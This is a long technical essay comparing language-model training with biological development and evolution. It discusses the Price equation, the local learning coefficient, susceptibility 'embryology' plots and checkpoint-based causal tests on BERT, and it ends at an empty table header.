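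A defender could repair the argument by adding that a network in training has no competitors. But that premise would then provide all the support for comparing training to development, and it would support the comparison just as strongly if nobody had saved any checkpoints.

### Individuals, repeatability and selection

A tadpole remains the same animal as it develops into a frog, whereas a population can evolve without any of its members changing. Training overwrites one set of weights many thousands of times, so a training run is naturally described as one network changing over time.

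A training run resembles development in that each update replaces the old weights with a single new set. Developers may save a copy of the old weights, but it does nothing until someone uses it. Describing each update as a birth, with the old weights as the parent and the new weights as its only child, would not make training evolution. Lenski and colleagues quote the philosopher Daniel Dennett's three conditions for evolution, which are replication, variation and differential fitness. If every parent has exactly one child, there are no differences in fitness. In Avida, a parent usually survives alongside its offspring, and either may copy itself many times or not at all.

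Development is also more repeatable than evolution. Frog embryos of one species pass through much the same stages in the same order. To find out how repeatable evolution is, researchers have to run it several times from the same start, as biologists have done with bacteria and Lenski and colleagues did with programs. The 23 populations that evolved EQU took between 51 and 721 steps to evolve it. Their solutions needed between 17 and 43 instructions, and each simpler operation was missing from at least one of the organisms whose offspring first performed EQU.

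Networks can learn in the same order whether they are trained by gradient descent or by a genetic algorithm, which copies the best networks in a population and randomly changes the copies' weights. In *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, Midler and Pan Vazquez (2025) used both methods to train small networks to match plants and animals with their attributes. With either method, the networks learned to separate plants from animals first, then finer groups such as birds and fish, and finally individual items. This order follows the structure of the data, so we can't use it to tell whether a network developed or evolved.

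Other runs diverge. The clusters of models that Saphra mentions in The Gradient were text classifiers trained with different seeds, and one cluster handled new examples better than another. As training went on, models near the centre of a cluster became more firmly fixed in it, while some others crossed over to the better cluster. That seems closer to populations settling on different solutions than to embryos reaching one adult form. But development can also diverge, as when a female honeybee larva becomes a queen or a worker depending on what it eats. Repeatability is therefore a weak criterion for telling development from evolution, and training is only partly repeatable.

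Training differs from evolution more clearly in how change happens. In Avida, mutations occur whether or not they help, and competition determines which of them spread. In an ordinary training run, gradient descent calculates one update at each step and keeps it, rather than trying several and choosing the best. Even if an update makes the network worse at predicting text outside the current batch, the next step starts from that worse network. Selection does happen around a run, for example when developers abandon a failed stretch of training and restart, or train several models and release one.

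A training run resembles development more than evolution on two of the three criteria, and the third is mostly inconclusive. But training works by reducing a measured error, and an embryo doesn't grow that way, so the closest match in an animal's life is learning.

### What the Price equation leaves open

The contrast between selection and adjustment is much harder to see in the mathematics. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, writes natural selection and gradient descent in the same form. Frank, an evolutionary biologist, starts from an equation that describes how the average of a trait changes over a generation:

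Δθ̄ = Cov(w, θ) + E(w Δθ)

Here θ is the value of the trait in one individual, and θ̄ is the population's average. Frank uses the same letter for traits and for a network's weights. An individual's relative fitness w is its number of offspring divided by the average number. The first term is the covariance between fitness and the trait, which is positive if individuals with more of the trait leave more offspring. The second term is the average difference in the trait between offspring and parent, with each parent weighted by its fitness.

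For example, suppose half of a population of stick insects are 9 cm long and half are 11 cm, and they reproduce without mating, as many stick insects do. The long ones leave three times as many offspring, so their relative fitness is 1.5 and the short ones' is 0.5. The covariance is 0.5 cm. If all the offspring are 0.1 cm shorter than their parents, the second term is −0.1 cm, and the average length goes from 10 cm to 10.4 cm.

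Frank then rewrites the first term as a slope multiplied by a variance. In the example, fitness rises by 0.5 for each extra centimetre, and the variance in length is 1, which again gives 0.5. With many traits, the slopes become a list f, and the variances and covariances become a table M. Two further terms cover everything else:

Δθ = M f + b + ξ

The term b contains changes that don't come directly from the slopes, and ξ is random noise. Gradient descent fits this form if f is the downhill slope of the loss and the learning rate η replaces M. The noise comes from random batches of text. Adam, which Pythia's developers used, also fits, because its average of recent slopes contributes to b and its average of their squares rescales M. To get from a population to a single network, Frank lets the variation shrink until the members are nearly identical. The slope across the population then becomes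 the ordinary gradient at one point.

This result can't settle whether training is a kind of evolution. Frank calls the law "simply a notational partition of change" and says it isn't an empirical hypothesis. Once M, f and the other terms are known, anyone can calculate the update without knowing whether there was a population. The law therefore covers many cases, but we can't use it to distinguish a population of a thousand insects from a single network.

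The original Price equation, before Frank takes the limit, is more informative here. For a single network, relative fitness is always 1, because the network is its own average. Nothing varies, so the covariance is zero and the whole change falls in the second term. The first term measures how some lineages outgrow others, and the second measures how members of a lineage change, so training counts as direct adjustment under this equation.

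The two versions of M also support different inferences. Selection can change a trait only if the trait varies within the population. If every stick insect were exactly 10 cm long, the variance in length would be zero, and greater length couldn't spread until a mutation produced it. So a biologist can explain a missing trait by a lack of variation. In a neural network, developers choose the learning rate, and gradient descent can move any weight with a nonzero gradient. If a model lacks some ability, the cause must be something else, perhaps the data or the shape of the loss.

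### Rival matches for evolution and learning

People who work on AI often compare training with the history of human intelligence. That history includes at least the evolution of the brain and the learning each person does over a lifetime, and they disagree about which of the two training corresponds to.

Buckman's *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution* argues that training resembles evolution rather than human learning. Training a language model takes several orders of magnitude more text than a person ever sees. Teaching a trained model a new skill by fine-tuning takes a large dataset, where a person might need one explanation, and it can badly damage the model's other skills. These facts are puzzling if training is like human learning, but less so if it is like evolution, which took billions of years to compress our ancestors' experience into DNA. Buckman instead compares human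 learning to in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from instructions or examples in its input while its weights stay fixed.

Andrej Karpathy, who worked at OpenAI in its early days, makes a similar comparison more cautiously. In Dwarkesh Patel's 2025 podcast interview, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he calls pretraining "crappy evolution". A zebra can run a few minutes after birth, so evolution must have built that ability in. Developers don't know how to run evolution, so they have models imitate text from the internet, which gives the models a lot of built-in knowledge to start from. Karpathy is wary of pushing the analogy further, because animals came from a very different process.

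Patel objected that human DNA, at about three gigabytes, is far too small to specify every connection in a brain, whereas a file of weights specifies the whole network. Evolution therefore seems to have given humans a way of acquiring knowledge rather than the knowledge itself. Karpathy partly agreed, replying that pretraining both stores knowledge and builds the circuits that let a model learn in context. He suspects that the stored knowledge holds models back, and would like to remove some of it. Buckman mentions, as a related weakness in his own analogy, that large language models already have more parameters than human DNA could encode.

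Patel also compared how much a model retains from training and from its input. He calculated that the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3 has room for about 0.07 bits per token of training text. When it reads a passage, it holds about 320 kilobytes of working data per token, some 35 million times as much. This is good evidence that learning in the weights and learning in context work differently, but it doesn't show that learning in the weights resembles evolution. Karpathy likened what is in the weights to a hazy memory of something read a year ago, which is a product of lifetime learning.

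Steven Byrnes argued for the opposite match in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (artificial general intelligence). He compares the human genome to the code that developers write, a lifetime of learning to training, and an adult's way of thinking to the trained model. Engineers take the place of evolution, and he calls their work "intelligent design". Developers do use automated searches to choose a network's architecture (the arrangement of its parts) or settings such as the learning rate. But Byrnes doesn't think these searches are comparable to evolution, because they adjust a handful of numbers in an algorithm that people designed, whereas evolution produced the brain from scratch.

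He expects this division of labour to last mainly because automated design suits programs that are very complicated but need little compute to run, such as image classifiers. Learning algorithms rest on a few simple principles, and a single trial can occupy a supercomputer for weeks. That explains why people rather than automated searches designed the learning algorithms he discusses, but it is a weaker reason to think that they always will.

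The "sharp left turn" is a predicted jump in AI abilities, like the one that human culture produced after millions of years of slow evolution. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope (2023) makes the structural difference more precise by describing evolution as a search over learners. Each animal learns throughout its life, and everything it learned, apart from what culture passes on, is lost when it dies. The balance of genes in the species shifts slightly, and the next generation starts again. If a brain makes two updates a second, a 20-year generation contains about 1.2 billion learning updates for one step of evolution.

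A developer who copied this arrangement would repeatedly train a network, delete it and alter the recipe slightly. In practice, developers search over architectures and settings with small models and put most of their computing power into one large run. *A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* summarises Pope's view of that run as "more like a single, continuous lifetime", which fits the criteria above. Evolution's closest counterpart is then the small search around the run.

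Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, places pretraining between evolution and human learning. In another interview with Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026), he starts from the same puzzle as Buckman, that models need trillions of tokens and people don't. His explanation is that a human brain begins with its regions already connected to particular inputs and outputs, while a model begins as random weights, so pretraining has to do part of what evolution did for people as well as part of what learning does. He places in-context learning between long-term and short-term human learning, and says he doesn't have the full answer.

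| | Counterpart of evolution | Counterpart of lifetime learning |
|---|---|---|
| Buckman | Gradient descent | In-context learning |
| Byrnes | Engineers writing the code | Training |
| Pope | Search over architectures and settings | Training |
| Amodei | No exact counterpart; pretraining does part of the work | No exact counterpart; pretraining and in-context learning share the work |

These views conflict less than the table suggests. Buckman and Karpathy mostly match processes by what they provide, while Byrnes and Pope match them by how they are organised. What each process provides matters for explaining why models need so much text, and Amodei's answer seems the most useful for that question. Organisation matters more to someone reading a series of checkpoints, who wants to know how one state turned into the next, so Byrnes and Pope have the better match for that purpose.

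One factual disagreement is over how much a model can learn within its input. Byrnes thinks that a system has to keep changing what it has stored to build new understanding on top of old, and that the kind of learning GPT-3 did within its input wouldn't be enough. Amodei says that current models learn and adapt very well within a long input. Buckman's analogy gets better as more of the important learning happens within the input.

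It is also unclear whether any of these analogies predict anything. In the online exchange *Does evolution ~= AI have predictive power apart from doom?*, one participant lists parallels between evolution and neural networks. Models overfit their training data, much as species become too specialised for one habitat. Models trained on a new task lose circuits they needed for the old one, much as species in a new environment lose structures they no longer use. Another participant replies that people found these parallels after the fact. This participant says that brain research has at least inspired some network designs, such as convolutional networks for images, but knows of no such case for evolution, and adds that a little knowledge of neural networks is a better guide than either analogy. That seems right, and it is a reason to judge an analogy by the particular inferences it supports rather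 than by the number of parallels.

### Where development fails as a comparison

A fertilised egg contains no brain. Its DNA guides cells as they divide, move and specialise, and the brain's wiring forms during this process. A language model usually has all its weights from the start, and training only changes their values. Byrnes's comparison of the code to the genome is reasonable in that both come before learning. But the code fixes only the network's layout and learning rule, and it contains no equivalent of a growth programme that determines where each structure forms.

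Selection also shaped embryonic development. Erden and Faltings (2025), in *Evolutionary Developmental Biology Can Serve as the Conceptual Foundation*, describe how regulatory genes switch other genes on and off as a body forms. Small changes to these switches can have large effects, such as extra fingers in humans or eyes in the wrong place on a fruit fly. The switches also help explain why bodies have separate parts that can change without disrupting the rest. Erden and Faltings argue that standard neural networks have nothing equivalent.

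An embryo goes through its stages because ancestors that developed this way left descendants, so it makes sense to ask what each stage contributes, though some contribute nothing. A network at step 5,000 has no such ancestors. Developers reuse recipes that worked in earlier runs, but they choose them for stable training and good final results, and rarely for a structure that appears halfway. The comparison with embryos therefore gives us no reason to assume that an unexpected structure in an early checkpoint has a function.

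An experiment by Midler and Pan Vazquez suggests that an evolved starting point can make learning much faster. They used the nested arrangement that Pope describes. Each network in a population learned by gradient descent, and the researchers then scored it. The best networks passed on their weights from before learning, with random changes, so nothing a network learned reached the next generation directly. After 4,000 generations, the networks were no better at the plants-and-animals task before learning than the first generation had been. But they learned it in 148 passes through the data, compared with 1,597 for networks that had not evolved.

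Networks from late generations also no longer learned the broad categories before the narrow ones. The networks were very small and the task was simple, so the size of the speed-up may not carry over to language models. Still, the broad-to-narrow order in the ordinary runs depended partly on starting from random weights, which no animal does.

Training differs most from embryonic development in how much the outcome depends on outside input. An embryo needs oxygen, warmth and nutrients, but these don't usually determine where its heart forms. Training text determines most of what a language model learns. The same starting weights would become a very different model if trained on French novels rather than computer code. In this respect, training is more like a child learning a language than an embryo growing. Language learning and embryonic growth are both part of ontogeny, which covers the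 whole lifetime, but as analogies they support different inferences.

Karpathy points out that much of what looks like learning in animals is really the brain maturing. Maturation is a good explanation when children raised in very different surroundings develop an ability at the same age. It is a much less obvious explanation if two sizes of Pythia develop an ability at the same step, because both models trained on the same text in the same order. A researcher can test whether the text explains the shared timing by changing it.

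## Developmental stages and body plans in a single run

A chick embryo grows continuously, but embryologists divide the three weeks between laying and hatching into 46 stages. Viktor Hamburger and Howard Hamilton, who published the series in 1951, defined the stages by visible features because age is a poor guide to how far an embryo has developed. Warmer eggs develop faster, and even embryos kept together can differ by hours. On the second day, for example, blocks of tissue called somites form in pairs along the back, and an embryo with ten pairs is at stage 10 whatever its age.

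A stage in a continuous process is more than a convenient label if we can use it to infer something that wasn't part of its definition. For example, an embryo with ten pairs of somites also has a brain with three visible swellings and a heart that has begun to bend to the right. Stages can also help us predict the results of experiments. In the early twentieth century, Hans Spemann moved pieces of tissue between newt embryos at different times relative to gastrulation, when cells move inwards and form layers. Future brain tissue that he grafted among future skin became skin if he moved it early in gastrulation, but brain tissue if he moved it afterwards.

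Training steps are as poor a guide to developmental stage as hours, since a run with larger batches or a higher learning rate may get further in the same number of steps. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for stages that don't depend on the step count or a list of abilities chosen in advance.

### The local learning coefficient

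Many of a network's weights can usually change a little without making its predictions worse. The local learning coefficient (LLC), written λ, measures how tightly the data constrain the weights. Consider all the settings near the current weights that raise the loss by no more than ε, and call their volume V(ε). As ε shrinks towards zero, the volume follows this law:

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m − 1)

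Here c is a constant and m is a second geometric quantity. In simple cases m equals 1 and the logarithm drops out, so halving ε divides the volume by 2^λ. A larger λ therefore means that good settings become scarce faster as ε shrinks.

Suppose a model has two weights and its loss is w₁² + w₂². The settings with loss below ε form a disc of area πε, so λ is 1. If the loss is w₁² alone, the second weight has no effect, the disc becomes a strip of width 2√ε, and λ falls to 1/2. If the loss is w₁² + w₂⁴, the second weight matters but the loss is very flat near zero, and λ is 3/4. Steepness alone doesn't change λ, since 100w₁² + w₂² also gives 1. The LLC is therefore roughly half the number of weights that the data determine, with loosely constrained weights counting for less.

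Researchers can't measure this volume directly in a model with millions of weights. They start at a checkpoint and take random steps that favour low loss and are pulled back towards the start. Then they compare the average loss along the way with the loss at the checkpoint:

λ̂ = nβ × (average loss nearby − loss at the checkpoint)

The factor nβ depends on the amount of data and on how strongly the steps favour low loss. Strictly, the LLC is defined only at a local minimum of the loss, and a mid-training checkpoint usually isn't at one. Hoogland and colleagues still got stable estimates by keeping the random steps close to the checkpoint. They describe why this works as an open problem.

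Hoogland and colleagues use Bayesian statistics to motivate finding stages this way. With n examples, a Bayesian learner prefers the region of weights with the lowest value of roughly nL + λ log n, where L is the loss and λ is the LLC. Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.50 and an LLC of 10, and a complex one has a loss of 0.49 and an LLC of 30. The learner prefers the simple solution until about 20,000 examples, then switches to the complex one. Flat stretches in the LLC over training might then be pauses between such switches. But gradient descent isn't Bayesian inference, and they present the theory as motivation for the method rather than proof that it works.

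### Five stages in a small language model

Hoogland and colleagues trained a transformer with about three million weights for 50,000 steps. It had two layers of eight attention heads, without the other processing layers found in most language models. They smoothed the curve of LLC estimates, calculated its slope against the logarithm of time, and put a stage boundary wherever the slope was zero or nearly zero. This gave five stages, and they then looked for matching changes in the model.

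| Stage | Steps | Change in behaviour | Change inside the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | Learns which token tends to follow the current one | None reported |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | Learns common sequences of three or four tokens | Begins to use information about each token's position |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | None reported | Two first-layer heads increasingly attend to the previous token |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | Gets better at using earlier text to predict later text | Two second-layer heads become induction heads |
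| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | None found | None found |

The heads that change in LM3 and LM4 make up the induction circuit, which completes repeated phrases. The model splits the surname "Dursley" into "D", "urs" and "ley". When "D" appears again, an induction head attends to the token that followed the earlier "D" and raises the probability of "urs". It can locate that token because a first-layer head has already passed along which token came before each position.

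Four of the stages, LM1 to LM4, do seem to mark real changes in the model. The method found them without information about induction heads, and they appeared in all five runs with different seeds. The loss curve doesn't show the boundaries clearly. Standard measures of the loss's curvature missed three of the four boundaries that the LLC revealed in a second model, a transformer with about 50,000 weights that learned to fit straight-line relationships from examples.

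LM5 covers two-thirds of the run, but Hoogland and colleagues found no explanation for it or for the last of the second model's five stages. Their measurements may have missed a real change, or the model may only have been refining what it had already learned. In three of the five language-model runs, the method split LM5 further, but they draw no conclusions from the split because the estimates are noisy late in training. They acknowledge that the stage boundaries depend on the spacing of checkpoints, the amount of smoothing and the slope they count as flat.

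Some details of the earlier stages are also unresolved. The heads of the induction circuit began to connect during LM2, before their attention patterns or the model's predictions changed measurably. During LM3 the LLC fell, although the usual theory describes a series of increases. A one-layer model went through the same changes in behaviour at step 900, but they coincided with the second boundary instead of the first. So a stage number from one architecture can't be applied to another, just as stage 10 in a chick does not correspond to stage 10 in a frog.

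These stages have not yet been shown to predict anything new. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes the evidence for the LLC as largely retrospective, because researchers detect transitions and match them to known events only after training. Nobody has yet used the LLC to predict a transition before it happened. Spemann's experiment suggests another test, in which researchers would make the same change to the training data at different stages and check whether the results differ as predicted.

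*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) applied the LLC to a program that learned to find short paths through a grid. The program's performance improved in jumps between plateaus, and the LLC of one plateau was similar across 25 seeds (28.4 ± 5.7). This is useful evidence that the plateau is repeatable, though again in a very small system.

### Token sequences as cells

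*Embryology of a Language Model* uses the same small language model but divides up its responses to text rather than its training time. The basic measurement, called susceptibility, relates one attention head to one prediction. Consider a passage x followed by a token y. The researchers vary the weights around a checkpoint and record φ, the rise in overall loss due to changes in that head. They also record the loss on y, written ℓ, minus the average loss L. The susceptibility is the covariance of the two with its sign reversed:

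χ = −Cov(φ, ℓ − L)

Suppose changes to a head that hurt the model in general are especially bad for predicting the second "cat" in "the cat … the cat". The covariance is then positive, so the susceptibility is negative, and the researchers say the head "expresses" that continuation. If the susceptibility is positive, they say the head "suppresses" it. "Suppresses" is too strong, because susceptibilities average to zero over all tokens, and a positive value may mean only that the head helps this token less than it helps most others.

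The model has 16 heads, so each token in its context gets a list of 16 susceptibilities, one per head. Biologists describe a cell with a similar list, its gene expression profile, which records how active each gene is. Muscle and nerve cells carry the same genes but use them differently. In the paper's analogy, a token sequence is a cell, the heads are its genes, and the list of susceptibilities is its expression profile. Biologists often plot expression profiles with UMAP, a program that reduces long lists of numbers to two or three dimensions and tries to keep close neighbours together. The researchers used UMAP to plot the susceptibilities of 260,000 token sequences.

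The main problem with this match is that a cell is part of the embryo, whereas a token sequence is a test input that the researchers chose. Token sequences also don't divide to produce new ones, as cells do. Elsewhere the paper has a better match, to experiments in which biologists expose cells to a drug and see which genes respond together. The token sequence then corresponds to the drug, and the heads still correspond to genes. But nothing in this version corresponds to the many cells that make up a body, so it gives no reason to expect a body plan.

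### The serpent and its fin

The researchers published UMAP plots for the checkpoints at steps 900, 9,000, 17,500 and 49,900. The points form a long, thin shape that they call a rainbow serpent. It is thin because the 16 susceptibilities mostly rise and fall together. The main axis, which the researchers call the anterior–posterior axis, runs from tail to head and accounts for 98.81% of the variance at step 900 and 95.19% at the end. The second axis runs from belly to back and accounts for 2.6% at the end.

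Between steps 9,000 and 17,500, the serpent thickens from belly to back as tokens that complete repeated phrases separate from the rest. Among those tokens, the share of variance along the second axis rises from 2.3% to 6.4%. The induction circuit forms over the same period, and its heads strongly influence the direction of that axis. This is a good check on the method, but the researchers already knew about the circuit.

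The "spacing fin" was new. It consists of spaces, line breaks and similar tokens that follow other such tokens, as in indented code. These tokens had separated from the rest of the plot by step 9,000 and later rejoined it as a fin. Tokens further out along the fin tend to follow longer runs of spaces, which suggests that the model counts them in some way, though the researchers don't know how. They suspect that the fin is prominent partly because of how their tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, handles spaces.

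UMAP can mislead here because it doesn't reliably preserve distances between far-apart groups and tends to make dense and sparse regions look equally crowded. The researchers reply that their claims depend on which points are near each other, which UMAP represents better. They varied its main setting from 15 neighbours to the equivalent of 8,000 and dismissed any feature that didn't appear every time. They also calculated average susceptibilities without UMAP, and these change steadily as the number of preceding spaces grows.

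This reply is convincing that the spacing tokens are a distinct group, but less convincing about the anatomy. The fin disappears in a plot of the three axes with the most variance, so what sets it apart probably lies in directions that account for less than 2% of the variance. It could still be real, since a small difference can be consistent, but UMAP makes it look like a major part of a body.

All four seeds ended with a similar overall shape and a fin. The researchers call this a universal body plan and suggest that the architecture and training data produce it. The seeds developed it differently, with the spacing tokens breaking away early in seeds 1 and 2 but not in seeds 3 and 4.

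### What the biological vocabulary added

The comparison with embryos helped the researchers by giving them the idea of plotting susceptibilities as biologists plot gene expression. It also led them to look for other changes in shape once the known circuit had shown up as one, which is how they found the fin. But embryology gave them no reason to expect a group of spacing tokens, or that the group would detach and rejoin. "Dorsal" and "ventral" are names for the two ends of a statistical axis, and replacing them with "positive" and "negative" would not change any result.

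Predictions came later, and they came from the mathematics of susceptibilities. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, reasoned that if susceptibilities show how a model responds to a small change in its data, then researchers can work backwards from a desired response to the data that would produce it:

dh = χ⁺ dμ

Here dμ is the desired change in the model's structure, dh is the change in how much weight each kind of training example gets, and χ⁺ is a form of inverse of the table of susceptibilities. In a three-million-parameter model, giving more weight to examples chosen with this equation made the induction circuit form sooner, while giving them less weight delayed or prevented its formation. Wang and Murfet also stunted the spacing fin and grew a similar one for brackets and other delimiters.

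A model learns to complete repeated phrases sooner if it trains on more of them, which isn't very surprising. A second experiment is more impressive. Small transformers learned to classify strings of brackets, and two rules fitted all the training examples. One rule checked whether the brackets were properly nested, and the other whether there were equal numbers of opening and closing ones. Wang and Murfet used susceptibilities to identify strings that were almost nested or had almost equal numbers of each bracket, and changing how often these appeared shifted the share of models that learned each rule. The theory assumes that gradient descent favours the same solutions as Bayesian inference, which they acknowledge is still a hypothesis.

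*Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the embryology paper's four researchers and two others, studies a larger model, Pythia-14M, and compares the method to spectroscopy, the study of materials through their response to light. It treats each token sequence as a probe, much like the drug in the better biological match. Before looking for groups, the researchers remove the variation that all the attention heads share, because it would swamp everything else. This variation is essentially the axis that had run from the serpent's tail to its head. They describe their UMAP plots as "purely illustrative" and identify groups with a separate algorithm.

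### Larger models

Gordon and colleagues found 510 groups of token sequences in Pythia-14M. For example, one group contains multiplication signs in algebra, and another contains asterisks that mark italics. About half the groups matched features that a different interpretability method had found in Pythia-70M. The groups also persisted when the researchers recalculated the susceptibilities in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion weights, although searching for groups from scratch in the larger models found only 241 to 358. This suggests that the method can find real structure well beyond the original toy model. But it describes finished models and doesn't show how the groups formed. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) has since used susceptibilities to reweight the training data of a reward model, which scores other models' answers, in order to correct its biases.

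The most direct test of whether the geometry tracks development in a large model gave more discouraging results. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, studied how Pythia-1B matches brackets. They intervened on the model to identify a circuit of 26 of its 144 components. They then compared each component's geometry with the damage from disabling it, at all 154 checkpoints.

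At the final checkpoint, the LLC and the damage ranked components similarly, with a correlation of 0.64, but the correlation was only 0.16 on brackets in natural text. Across training, changes in a related measure of curvature tracked changes in damage, with a median correlation of 0.51. When Ji and colleagues replaced each component's damage with the median for the whole model, the correlation was still 0.50, so most of the agreement reflects a trend that all the components share. A measure closer to the LLC, which counts constrained directions, was more specific to each component, but its changes correlated at only 0.09 with changes in damage within the circuit.

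Ji and colleagues also found that the usual way of estimating the LLC moved Pythia-1B's weights by several times their typical size, enough to change its predictions, so those estimates don't describe the checkpoint's immediate surroundings. This may not apply to the much smaller model that Hoogland and colleagues studied, but it is a good reason not to assume that the stages they found will carry over to large models.

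### A rule from child psychology

Developmental psychology offers a more practical rule, which is to sample densely while a change is happening. Psychologists who test children once a year can see that a child's way of solving problems has changed, but not how. Robert Siegler championed the microgenetic method, in which observations should begin before the change, continue until it is over, and be frequent compared with its speed. Researchers should also examine each attempt rather than only average scores. In a study published in 1989, Siegler and Eric Jenkins followed four- and five-year-olds for 11 weeks as they learned to add by counting up from the larger number. The children often went back to older methods after discovering the new one, which tests given only before and after the change would have missed.

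The rule suits checkpoints even better than children, because testing a checkpoint leaves it unchanged, while repeated testing gives a child practice. Researchers can also find roughly when a change happened and then go back to the checkpoints around it, if those were saved. Examining single attempts matters too, because if a model learned each of a thousand phrases suddenly but at different times, its average score would still rise smoothly.

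Hoogland and colleagues saved a checkpoint every ten steps and used every hundredth step for most of their analysis, which gave them about 20 measurements within LM3, the shortest stage after the first. The embryology paper's average susceptibilities cover the whole run, but its UMAP plots skip from step 900 to step 9,000, so they miss nearly all of LM2 and LM3.

In seed 1, the spacing tokens had broken away by step 9,000 and begun to rejoin by step 17,500. In seeds 3 and 4, the tokens may never have broken away, or they may have broken away and rejoined between two plots. The researchers also compared all four seeds at the same steps, although the stage boundaries differ slightly between seeds. This is like comparing embryos by age instead of stage. Plotting more of the intervening checkpoints and aligning them by stage could show whether these runs really developed differently.

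## What the order of appearance shows about cause

The bones of a newborn baby's skull have not yet joined, and the gaps between them let the head change shape as it passes through the birth canal. The gaps can't have evolved for this purpose, because they are older than live birth in mammals. Charles Darwin pointed out in *On the Origin of Species* that the same gaps are found in young birds and reptiles, which only have to get out of a broken egg.

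Biologists often use order this way to test claims about function. They usually call a trait an adaptation for a function only if natural selection produced it because it served that function, so the trait can't have existed long before the function did. By this definition, feathers aren't an adaptation for flight, because fossils show that dinosaurs that couldn't fly already had them. Stephen Jay Gould and Elisabeth Vrba proposed the word "exaptation" in 1982 for traits that evolved for one reason, or for none, and later took on another role.

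Passing the test proves much less than failing it. A trait that arose at the same time as a function may be a by-product, as some biologists think the human chin is. It may also have been a prerequisite for something that evolved later, or it may be vestigial, like the small pelvic bones of whales, which have no hind legs. Vestigial traits can still have a use, and in male whales these bones anchor muscles that move the penis. Saphra's essay in The Gradient adds that traits may compete, as when a species with a keen sense of smell relies less on its eyes and its vision declines.

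Natural selection doesn't build a network's structures, so they aren't literally "adaptations", but we can still ask whether a structure contributes to an ability. Each possible answer predicts something about the checkpoints and about the results of two kinds of experiment.

| The structure is | Timing in the checkpoints | Preventing it from forming | Disabling it in the finished model |
|---|---|---|---|
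| A contributor to the ability | Together, or structure slightly first | Ability comes late, weak or not at all | Ability suffers |
| A prerequisite for learning the ability | Structure first, perhaps long before | Ability comes late or not at all | Perhaps no effect |
| A by-product | Any order, including together | No effect | Usually no effect |
| Vestigial | Structure appears early and outlasts its use | Early learning suffers | Little effect |
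| A competitor of the ability | One grows while the other stalls | Ability comes sooner or stronger | Hard to predict |

Timing alone can't separate a contributor from a by-product, but preventing the structure from forming can.

### Attention to grammar in BERT

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) carried out both parts of this programme on one structure. They trained BERT, a language model that fills in missing words instead of continuing a text. Training hides 15% of the tokens, and the model predicts each one from the words on both sides.

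In a fully trained BERT, some attention heads specialise in grammatical relations. One may link nouns to the adjectives that describe them, and another may link verbs to their objects. Chen and colleagues call this syntactic attention structure. To measure it, they picked the best head for each kind of relation and counted how often its strongest attention matched the grammatical links in 1,000 Wall Street Journal documents. They measured grammatical ability with BLiMP, a test with 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. Only one sentence in each pair is acceptable. For example, "These patients do respect themselves" is acceptable, but "These patients do respect himself" is not. The score is the fraction of pairs in which the model gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 0.50.

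They dated each change by the point where its curve bends upwards most sharply. For a score f, this is the step t that maximises:

[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

Suppose Δ is 5,000 steps. If the score rises by 1 point in the 5,000 steps before t and by 20 points in the 5,000 steps after it, the value at t is 19.

In three runs with different seeds, the loss fell steeply between about steps 20,000 and 30,000. Syntactic attention rose sharply at the start of this fall and then levelled off. The loss kept falling, and grammar scores began to rise sharply soon after the attention had changed. The jumps remained when Chen and colleagues replaced pass-or-fail scores with continuous ones, and when they measured progress by how far the weights had moved instead of by steps. The learning rate had stopped rising at step 10,000, so that change can't have triggered the jumps.

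### A regular order without a cause

Babies usually get their first teeth before they learn to walk, but walking doesn't depend on teeth. Both result from the child's growth. A structure and an ability in a network can likewise both result from a third change, and if the structure responds to that change slightly sooner, it will appear first in every run.

Order can also come from the data. Trott describes 2024 work in which Tyler Chang and colleagues compared language models during training with n-gram models, which predict a word by counting how often it has followed the previous n − 1 words. The language models first came to resemble a model based only on how common each word is, at around step 1,000. They then most resembled models based on sequences of two, three, four and five words, in that order. Later work, including a 2026 study by Michaelov and colleagues, found the same progression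 in many models of different sizes and with different training texts.

Networks may learn short sequences before longer ones because the short ones are more common. Any particular five-word sequence is much rarer than the words in it, so a network that learned each length independently, as soon as it had seen enough examples, would go through the same order. The order therefore doesn't show that networks need the short sequences to learn the longer ones. Chen and colleagues also have some evidence against a strict dependence. When they suppressed syntactic attention, BERT improved first at using long stretches of context and only later at using short ones. BERT is a different kind of model and they used a different measurement, so this result shows only that other orders are possible.

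Liu and colleagues found that compound skills usually appear no earlier than their components, but this finding is open to the same doubt, since compound skills are also harder. The equivalent rule in biology is that if mutations affect fitness independently of one another, later mutations don't causally depend on earlier ones, as *Historical Contingency Causes Divergence in Adaptive Expression of the lac Operon* points out.

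In her interview with Quanta Magazine, Saphra argues that if a structure and a behaviour vary together across many training runs that differ only in their random seed, they are probably linked. Chen and colleagues made this comparison using 25 publicly released BERT models that differ only in their seeds. They found that models with more syntactic attention had neither better grammar nor lower loss.

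This result counts against a simple "more is better" relationship, but it doesn't rule out a causal one. Models may need a certain amount of syntactic attention to learn grammar and gain nothing from having more, and all 25 models may have had enough. In runs where Chen and colleagues encouraged syntactic attention, grammar began to improve rapidly before syntactic attention had finished growing, which hints at such a threshold.

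### Suppressing and encouraging the structure

To find out whether grammar depended on syntactic attention, Chen and colleagues changed what training rewarded. They added a term to the loss:

new loss = L + λ × (total attention between grammatically linked words)

A positive λ penalizes attention to grammatical partners, which suppresses the structure, while a negative λ encourages it. The table shows averages over three seeds after 100,000 and 300,000 steps. The loss excludes the added term, and GLUE is a collection of other language tasks on which the researchers fine-tuned each model.

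| Syntactic attention | Loss | Grammar (BLiMP) | Other tasks (GLUE) |
|---|---|---|---|
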